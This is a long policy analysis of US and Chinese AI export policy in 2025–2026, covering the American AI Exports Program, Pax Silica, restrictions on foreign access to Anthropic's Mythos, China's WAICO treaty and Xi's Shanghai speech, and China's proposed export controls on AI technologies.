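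Americans must also own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package. As an exception, an American company can offer another developer's open-weight model if it handles the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support itself, unless the developer is Chinese. An American firm could therefore offer a Brazilian ministry a French open-weight model but not DeepSeek's, even if both would run on the same American servers.

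In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. A South Korean chipmaker, for example, might lead the hardware layer of a package for South Korea but not of one for Vietnam. This partly answers Chatham House's objection, since an ally's companies can keep part of their home market, but the programme will not help them become leading suppliers elsewhere.

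There is no official list of countries that qualify, and the rules set no test for membership in the Action Plan's "alliance." Each consortium names at least one country or region where it wants to sell, and the department can approve any foreign market if it decides that approval serves the national interest. A proposal has a better chance if buyers there already want the technology and American diplomacy could influence a choice between American and Chinese suppliers.

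The order listed generous support: direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, insurance against political risk and paid feasibility studies. A group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state coordinates it. The April notice made weaker commitments. A consortium whose package is selected can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licence applications and priority when the department refers projects to federal lenders. The notice guarantees neither the licence nor the loan, so a consortium could be selected, find a buyer and still fail to get permission to ship the chips.

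### From a slow start to 33 packages

The order gave the department 90 days to establish the programme. Around that deadline, in October 2025, the department issued a request for information asking companies what guidance they needed. It circulated the request in a press release without formally posting it (Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025)). Officials said that companies had asked to comment before the call for proposals, and that such complex industries needed careful preparation. In November the department extended the comment period to 13 December, while some companies complained that the rollout was unclear (Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025)). The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump's order.

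American companies responded strongly once they could apply. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports that the department had received 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June. David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing that this was "probably three times" what officials had expected. His answer addresses the doubts about industry's interest but not the question of demand abroad, because a pre-set consortium can apply without an interested buyer.

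Staffing was also a concern at the same hearing. The Foreign Commercial Service, which promotes the packages overseas, has about 200 people and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Fogel said those offices covered about 95 per cent of the world's economic output. The places they don't cover must therefore be mostly small or poor economies, where foreign help with AI may matter most.

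On 16 November the department selected 33 consortia and renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". Under the department's timetable, a complete application filed on the last day should have received an answer in September. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia (Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026)).

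Salesforce, the business software company, leads another consortium. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with data management from Informatica and a mix of models from Salesforce and other companies. Such a package could help a government run its services, but it would not necessarily leave the country with a data centre or a model of its own.

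Selection brings government support but not a contract, and as of early December no company appears to have announced a foreign sale under any of the 33 packages. A second track, which opened for applications on 30 November, is for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

The second track probably suits foreign customers better, since they rarely need all five layers from one group. But it does not solve the problem of "additionality", which is whether government support leads to sales that would not have happened otherwise. Just Security's essay noted that the first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy American technology. It recommended that the government publish a list of priority countries, focus on those that might otherwise choose China,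 and require companies to name the specific obstacle that government help would remove.

The essay admits that this advice has drawbacks, because deals that need government support are also the most likely to fail commercially, and governments courted by both powers are the most likely to want suppliers from each. The department's looser approach avoids picking bad projects on political grounds, but it also makes it easy to count ordinary sales to South Korea or Britain as successes of the programme. To show that the programme works, officials would need to point to a buyer that was leaning towards a Chinese offer but chose an American one.

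### Pax Silica and the meaning of partnership

While the Commerce Department promotes American packages, the State Department works to secure the materials, factories and equipment those packages depend on. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Hudson Institute (2026) describes Pax Silica's purpose as building a secure supply chain for the silicon that AI requires. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next.

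Signatories of the declaration agree to strengthen critical supply chains and coordinate their economic security policies. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement about expanding access to AI, encouraging its use and building digital infrastructure, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026). That month the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

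In mid-November, ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They want to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes protecting the supply chain as a "shared endeavour" among them. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It is a step towards the common controls proposed in the Action Plan, reached by agreement without the threatened tariffs.

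The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds Pax Silica more transactional than Biden's policies and less focused on restricting access to frontier AI. Countries seem to be admitted for what they can contribute, and at least three members have committed funding. This helps explain why Qatar and the UAE joined so early. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a middle-tier country improved its position mainly by aligning its controls and security with Washington's.

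Membership in Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, does not guarantee access to American models. Britain and Japan had been members for six months when the June order cut them off from Anthropic's models along with everybody else. The Commerce Department decides on export licences, and the two countries' membership had no effect on the order.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later and discussed access for trusted partners. Trump's order of 2 June had used that phrase for organisations that might get a powerful model early, but the leaders at Evian were discussing whether a friendly country could count on getting the model at all. When the Commerce Department brought Mythos back on 26 June, it used the order's narrower meaning and approved particular American organisations, not allied states.

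The European Union nevertheless joined Pax Silica that same month. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it wanted more resilient supply chains, closer coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business. These are mostly an industrial supplier's reasons. Europe can sell to the American-led supply chain even if its companies cannot be sure of keeping access to the best American models.

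### How much to sell, and to whom

Few people in Washington object to selling AI to Britain or Japan. The disagreement is over sales to China and the conditions to place on countries from which chips might reach China.

Those who want to sell more chips abroad can point out that President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that chip exports needed no further restrictions. They usually argue that foreign sales fund the next generation of American chips and keep programmers used to American hardware, while refusing a customer gives that business to a Chinese chipmaker.

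Liz O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at the industry group TechNet, argues more narrowly that the Bureau of Industry and Security already has enough authority over advanced chips but lacks the resources for enforcement, so Congress should fund the bureau instead of adding new mandates. A Lawfare essay goes further and calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale", because China narrowed its gap with the United States while they were in force. But it accepts that export controls could be justifiable for a model with hacking abilities like Mythos's.

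On the other side, Anthropic published a policy paper in 2026 with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States secures its lead in computing power, and in the other, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity for 2026 at four per cent of Nvidia's. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, while TechNet represents companies that want to sell.

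Congress has also been pressing for tighter enforcement. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills. A related bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, a measure the Action Plan only proposed exploring. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether controls alone will hold China back, partly because of smuggling.

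The administration is divided too. In July Trump's nominee to oversee export licensing, Abby Warren, told the Senate Banking Committee that controls were "among the most important tools" for keeping American technology out of adversaries' military programmes. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced her, spoke of a race with China to lead in AI (Prokerala's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026)). Fogel had used almost the same image earlier that month to promote exports.

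The Huawei figure weakens one argument for selling chips, that countries Washington refuses will buy them from China instead. If China can make so few, these countries have no large Chinese supply to turn to, at least for now. They may still run Chinese models on whatever hardware they can get, so the argument for market share is stronger for models and applications than for chips.

CNAS (2025) recommended promoting American packages of finished products to friendly buyers in third countries while limiting China's access to chip-making equipment. The limits would support American sales by leaving Chinese companies with less to export in competition. Public money would go only to strategically important sales that the market would not have delivered.

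They conflict when Washington restricts the technology it has been asking friendly buyers to adopt. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, told Axios in June that the sudden ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models showed that policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the export programme. An unnamed person in the industry said foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American products, since the government might switch them off at any time. *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), an account of the Axios report by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, includes both remarks.

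A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns about Fable (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Even if the ban was a response to one company's behaviour, that makes little practical difference to a bank in Tokyo that had built a service on the model. The bank lost access because of a dispute it had no part in, and it could not have prevented this by choosing its own partners more carefully.

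Foreign buyers got another mixed signal on 16 November. The Commerce Department named its 33 packages, and news came the same day of its rule on chips in foreign data centres, which also requires licences for five additional countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

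## The Chinese case for AI open to all countries

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, five weeks after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. It was the first time he had opened the conference in person, and he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The day before, 29 countries had joined China in signing a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. In the *Full text* (2026) of the speech, released by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi never accuses the United States by name. He argues that countries need AI to develop, that leaving poorer ones behind would create a "new historical injustice", and that no state should place its own security above that of others.

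### Why exclusion would be unjust

Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that industrialised early sold cheap manufactured goods and spent the profits on more machines, ships and weapons. Latecomers bought the goods, often on the sellers' terms. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) traced Xi's phrase "new historical injustice" to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. In the First Opium War, for example, Britain used steam-powered warships against China and then forced it to open its ports and give up Hong Kong.

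AI could widen the economic gap between countries in a similar way. If clinics, factories and schools in one country use strong models and those in another do not, the first country becomes more productive, and its companies earn more and can pay for the next generation of models. The second has to buy access out of a smaller income and has little say over the price or the rules. Catching up costs more the longer this continues.

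Withholding a model is also harder to justify than withholding a machine. A factory that gives away its steam engine no longer has one, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and keep the original, so the reasons for refusing a copy have to be revenue or security. Xi added a claim about who owns the technology, calling AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Developers train their models on text, pictures and code from all over the world, which is a good reason to share the benefits widely. But it doesn't show that a company must give away a model it spent billions training. Chinese developers charge for their services too.

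A country can have equal access in this sense without training a frontier model. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning commission, said in November that China would argue for all countries to develop AI suited to their own cultures and needs, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026). For example, Laos could further train an existing open-weight model on Lao text and local farming advice, using far less computing power than the original developer did.

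The argument is weaker as a complaint about American law. Washington's strictest controls apply to China and a few other states, and the ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A rural clinic in Malawi is more likely to be held back by a lack of reliable electricity, money and trained staff than by American export rules. Capacity building could help with those problems, whereas lifting American controls would mainly help countries, most obviously China, that already have the means to use what they are now denied.

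### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai speech

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. The initiative's main principle is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems extends the principle to one-party states as well as poor countries. China also said it opposed exclusive blocs that hold back other countries' AI, and monopolies and unilateral sanctions that disrupt the supply chain.

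China then took the idea to the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with American support. Governments agreed to help developing countries with AI and to promote a business environment that is fair, open and non-discriminatory. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI. It does not settle whether a control on a chip with both civilian and military uses counts as discrimination, a question on which Washington and Beijing disagree.

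The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was more practical. Under 13 headings, China proposed cooperation in areas such as computing centres, clean electricity, data, technical standards and open-source communities. It called for technology resources to flow freely between countries, except sensitive ones. American officials would make a similar exception, and each government decides for itself what is sensitive.

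Xi's speech a year later made four points:

- Countries should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI to modernise old industries and build new ones.
- Governments should keep AI under human control through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept".
- AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures.
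- Countries should coordinate their rules and technical standards, recognise the important role of the United Nations, and help the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) to build capacity.

Xi was therefore not arguing against all control. He also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular. She discussed the speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In the same *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of Chinese models before release and stricter rules on what their developers can publish.

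### What the recurring phrases claim

"Overstretching" is the official English for *fanhua*, literally "to generalise". China uses the term to complain that a government has extended a legitimate concern, such as keeping weapons technology from an enemy, to ordinary commerce. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, call this a longstanding Chinese complaint and note that American-led restrictions have blocked China from some of the most advanced technology. China is therefore arguing for its own access as well as that of other countries.

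Xi didn't explain how to tell an overstretched security claim from a sound one, but he went on to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". This suggests a possible test: a government should count what its restriction does to other countries' safety as well as its own. The June order against Anthropic looks bad by that test, because a Japanese bank lost a tool that could have found flaws in its systems, although the danger Commerce Secretary Lutnick described came from military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The test is less favourable to China when a control is narrow. If Washington refuses chips to a laboratory that designs missiles, neighbouring countries may well be safer.

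Chinese authorities also interpret security broadly when it suits them, as when Beijing raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip. An American official could reasonably call that overstretching too.

In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China wanted an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to Global Times. In trade policy, non-discrimination usually means giving every country's buyers and sellers the same terms. The AI Diffusion Rule broke that principle by sorting countries into three tiers, and a list of trusted partners breaks it too. But a government that applied the principle without exception would have to sell a hacking tool to a hostile intelligence service on the same terms as to a hospital. The principle therefore needs a security exception, which the Chinese texts don't define.

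"Openness and sharing" is even vaguer. *Kaifang*, the Chinese word for openness, also describes the opening of China's economy after 1978. It can refer to published weights, foreign trade or a willingness to cooperate. Xi called on countries to "encourage" open source, which does not require any company to release anything.

The bilingual text of the speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), translates *gongzheng heli* as "just and equitable", though "fair and reasonable" is closer to the Chinese. Chinese diplomats use the phrase mainly to ask for a larger role for developing countries in making international rules, and WAICO is their attempt to provide that role.

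### WAICO from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at that year's Shanghai conference. Xi presented the idea to the leaders of Asia-Pacific economies on 1 November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he hoped it would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, had said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

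George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. Li proposed WAICO more than four months before the State Department launched Pax Silica, so it did not start as a response, though it may work as one.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. The other signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. South Africa also signed,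 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026).

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. The ministry announced the signings in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China now says there are 38 founding members. The original 29, these eight and China itself would equal that total, although Digital Policy Alert lists China among the 29.

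About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the AI governance meeting in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but many governments left without signing up to WAICO. No G7 government is named among its members. Schaefer wrote in July that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She found this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules made in institutions they did not build. But she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it was gaining ground. The eight later signatures add members in Southeast Asia, Africa, the Caribbean and the Caucasus, but none of the wealthy democracies that would make WAICO a general forum for AI.

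The treaty makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, but WAICO is not a UN agency. This fits awkwardly with Xi's call to recognise the UN's role, since a government that wants the UN to lead could put its money and proposals there. China's best answer is that a smaller organisation of willing members can start training people and writing standards without waiting for China and the United States to agree. Almost every country belongs to the UN, including the United States, and American and Chinese representatives set out rival approaches at a UN dialogue in early July.

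Much less is public about how WAICO will make decisions. The foreign ministry's account of the signing describes its purposes and seat but omits its voting rules, budget and the number of ratifications it needs. Those details will determine how equal its members are. Small countries could together outvote China if each member has one vote, but China would probably dominate if votes depend on financial contributions. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Even with equal votes, a host that pays for most of the staff and projects would have considerable influence over the organisation's work.

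A country that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until it also ratifies it under its own law. China's legislature ratified the founding text on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision by its Standing Committee. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. The other 37 countries had therefore only signed the text, and most would still have to approve it at home.

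Three days later, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China would work to get the organisation operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). By that description, WAICO would be more like an aid programme with a standards committee than a regulator. Neither Guo nor the ministry's account of the signing mentions any power to make members or companies share models.

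### What China has promised

Xi ended his speech with three commitments, which he said China would carry out over the next five years:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes;
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, and CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean;
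- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system built on AI, for 30 countries.

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. That could help a ministry train the people who buy and supervise its AI systems, but it would hardly change a country's supply of engineers. Xi also didn't say how long the courses would be, and a week-long seminar is worth much less than a year in a laboratory.

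MAZU could make a bigger difference in each country. Traditional forecasting needs a supercomputer to simulate the atmosphere, while a trained AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a much smaller machine. Poor countries often have few forecasters and little computing power, and earlier flood warnings can save lives. MAZU also raises few of the security worries that a hacking model does. China's weather service had already launched it at the 2025 conference, so the pledge was to extend an existing tool.

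Xi promised that China would "enable" countries to use MAZU, but he didn't say whether they would get their own copy or depend on Chinese servers. He also didn't say whether the six centres would house computers and engineers or mainly host conferences.

There is little evidence yet that China has delivered on these three pledges. When Guo spoke about WAICO in November, he described capacity building as future work and gave no figures for training places, centres or MAZU users. This isn't a failure less than five months into a five-year programme. China has also done some earlier work. An Asian diplomat told Reuters in July that China had "been making inroads" with Southeast Asian countries on AI capacity building, according to The Next Web. Progress could fairly be judged next year by the number of training places filled and the number of countries using MAZU for their own public warnings.

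The list does not include chips. Huawei displayed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system, at the conference, but Xi did not offer anyone free or subsidised computing. Countries that send engineers to Chinese courses will still need to find processors when the engineers return.

### Open-weight models as a public good

China's clearest contribution so far has been open-weight models, most of them made by private companies. The Next Web reported that Beijing presented these cheap models at the UN dialogue in July as a public good that could narrow inequality in AI. While Xi was in Shanghai, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model.

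State media drew the contrast with America much more bluntly than Xi had. In China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), the columnist Evan Freidin wrote that China treats AI as a tool for everyone, while in America an elite controls it. He argued that developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America could adapt Chinese models to their own languages without high costs, and so help shape a technology they had only consumed before. In the Global Times report *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), Ma and Zhang wrote that Chinese and foreign companies and experts had welcomed Xi's remarks.

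Freidin admitted that open weights carry a risk of misuse, but he was less careful in describing the two countries. The American AI Action Plan also supports open-weight models, and some American developers publish them. Freidin's remark that only China and the United States can develop AI on a large scale is also hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak as a developing country. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds that claim "increasingly strained" as China's economic power grows.

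Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop anyone from using it. Published model weights fit that definition quite well. A university in Senegal can download Kimi K3 without taking it from anyone, and nobody can revoke the copy.

The computers that run the weights are not a public good. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5,600 gigabytes, the combined memory of 70 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need 18 chips. Most universities would have to rent those chips from a cloud company or use a smaller, weaker model, so access to what the model can do remains very unequal even when everyone has equal access to the file.

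Public goods also tend to be scarce because the people who pay for them cannot charge everyone who benefits. Schaefer described this pressure on Chinese developers. As frontier training gets more expensive, closed models become a more tempting source of income, and publishing stronger models brings greater risks. She read Xi's endorsement of open source as a sign that China wasn't ready to give it up, but the endorsement was not a guarantee. Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese models.

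### The objection from censorship at home

China's government calls for AI to be open to all countries while limiting what its own people can learn from it. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites the overthrow of the state or harms national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. Chatbots in China usually refuse to answer questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the authorities block many of the foreign websites where people might look instead.

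Some of this censorship can reach people abroad who download the models. Developers can train a model to avoid certain subjects or to give the official view of them, and the effects of that training are part of the weights. A company can also filter a chatbot's answers on its own servers, but that filter isn't included in the download.

Costigan doubts that any of the documents published around the conference would persuade people that China puts equality and diversity above its political preferences. She points to Taiwan, where developers are building a language model from Taiwanese government data, the island's minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models and data. She writes that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. The example is a good one because the project adapts AI to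 a particular culture, as Xi recommends. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China, not a country, so the offer to "all countries" covers only those that Beijing recognises.

China answers the wider objection by appealing to sovereignty. In the 2023 initiative, it said that countries have equal rights whatever their social systems, and that AI suppliers should respect the laws of the countries they sell to. In July 2026 China's internet regulator published an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". On this view, access is a right of states, and each government decides how its people may use the technology. Brazil could therefore run a Chinese model under Brazilian law without adopting Chinese censorship, and China would have no duty to provide other countries with a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. China's 2023 rules apply only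 to services for the public in mainland China.

Open weights give this reply some practical support. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 further so that it would answer questions the original avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. A foreign government with a capable technical team could do the same. But the countries that China most wants to help have the fewest engineers, and a government without such a team might not notice that a model in its schools gives a slanted account of Xinjiang or Taiwan.

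Although Chinese officials say "AI for all", the rights in their texts belong mostly to countries. Officials can cite sovereignty to answer the charge that China treats foreign states unequally, but the principle does much less for people inside those states. If a WAICO member censors its own internet, equal access may give its government better censorship tools without helping its journalists.

The appeal to sovereignty also makes it harder for China to object to American controls. If Beijing can block foreign services on grounds of public order, Washington can claim a similar right to restrict its companies' exports on grounds of security. China could reply that censorship mainly affects its own citizens, while export controls harm people in other countries who had no say in them. That distinction is fair, but the same objection applies to any Chinese rule that keeps a model or a chip-making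 material from foreign buyers.

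## China's own controls on AI leaving the country

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the technology behind the country's largest models. Companies had to start registering some transfers abroad the same day. Earlier that year, Beijing had blocked the sale of an AI company to Meta, tightened its rules on overseas deals and talked to developers about limiting foreign access to their best models. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers China's technology export rules, says its support for international cooperation has not changed.

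### How openness and control fit together

Xi's first point in July was about openness, and his second was about keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the China analyst Graham Webster (2026) criticised readers who had noticed only the first. He traced the pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

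Chinese officials use terms broad enough to leave them plenty of room for interpretation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, so a promise of *anquan* can mean protection against foreign spies, faulty software or an AI system that escapes human control. Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the national AI plan of 2017. It meant sharing technology across the economy then, before the era of large language models. Today it includes open weights, but Xi was not announcing a new policy on them.

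Equal emphasis gives little guidance when the two goals conflict, as they do whenever a developer publishes a model useful to both businesses and criminals. Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance them. He pointed out that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their latest models, and inferred that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. They may also have been waiting for new rules to be finished. Work on the October proposal began in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

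China gains a good deal from open release. Programmers around the world have built Alibaba's Qwen models into their work, and some may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. A start-up that publishes a strong model attracts investors and staff. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and open release helps because people who download a model run it on their own machines. Webster adds that cheap Chinese models challenge the American companies' high prices, and that Beijing may enjoy this as an answer to the chip controls.

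Some observers expect Beijing to close its models once dissidents can use them to organise a revolt. Webster finds this unlikely, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor messages, and because the strongest models can require millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. The October proposal fits that view, since its outright bans would cover AI that generates malicious code.

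### Manus and the new limits on leaving

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. It was developed in China and drew wide attention in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. On 27 April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was an independent company again.

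This was the first prohibition the review office had disclosed, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Manus by then belonged to a holding structure in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, so formally one foreign company was buying another. The reviewers looked beyond the formal ownership to where the technology came from and how the intellectual property had left China. An institute at Fudan University called the company's route "bath-style" expansion, meaning that the move to Singapore was supposed to wash off its Chinese origin.

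The reasoning resembles Washington's when it applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A founder who moves from Wuhan to Singapore can no longer assume that a foreign buyer can buy the company. This keeps technology under Chinese control but makes Chinese start-ups riskier for foreign investors, who often get their money back only when somebody buys the company. Besides Manus, authorities investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export control law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

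In early June the authorities issued broad rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. A regulation on outbound investment from the State Council, China's cabinet, also took effect on 1 July. Nanfengchuang explains that this regulation works alongside the October proposal by governing what companies do with their staff and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state wants to keep.

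The Straits Times reported that China has also extended travel curbs to leading AI specialists at private firms. Officials and managers of state companies have long needed permission to go abroad. Travel matters because export licences can cover files and patents, but not the years of experience an engineer takes to a foreign laboratory. The curbs could also hinder the training that Xi has promised developing countries, if the best engineers cannot easily go there to teach.

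### The July meetings and the worry about Mythos

In June and early July MOFCOM led meetings with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the state planning commission attended. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, and The Straits Times carried the report on 8 July. By their account, the participants discussed:

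- limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, which might apply only to future ones;
- making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law;
- restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Neither the companies nor the two government bodies commented, so the details come from anonymous sources. The October proposal confirmed that MOFCOM was preparing export controls, but it left out the most drastic idea, a limit on foreigners' ordinary use of Chinese models.

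Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. The American policy of giving trusted defenders a head start does nothing to calm this fear, because Chinese banks and power companies run some of the same software as American ones but have no prospect of joining the list of trusted partners.

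Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has called on China to develop its own Mythos. His company sells security to the government and businesses, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Concern over Mythos has also prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If one of them succeeds, Chinese officials will have to decide whether to let anyone download it.

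A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed tiered controls at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them for domestic use. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the plan some standing but does not make it policy.

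Over the summer, companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit foreign adoption of Chinese AI, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They seem to have had some success. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some of the AI entries after the first draft and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has an obvious interest in presenting the rules as reasonable, but the long list of exemptions in the published version supports what the lawyers said.

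### What the October draft would control

The October measures come from the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine) and invited comments until 15 November. They also ordered companies to register certain exports of the same technologies immediately, without waiting for the final catalogue.

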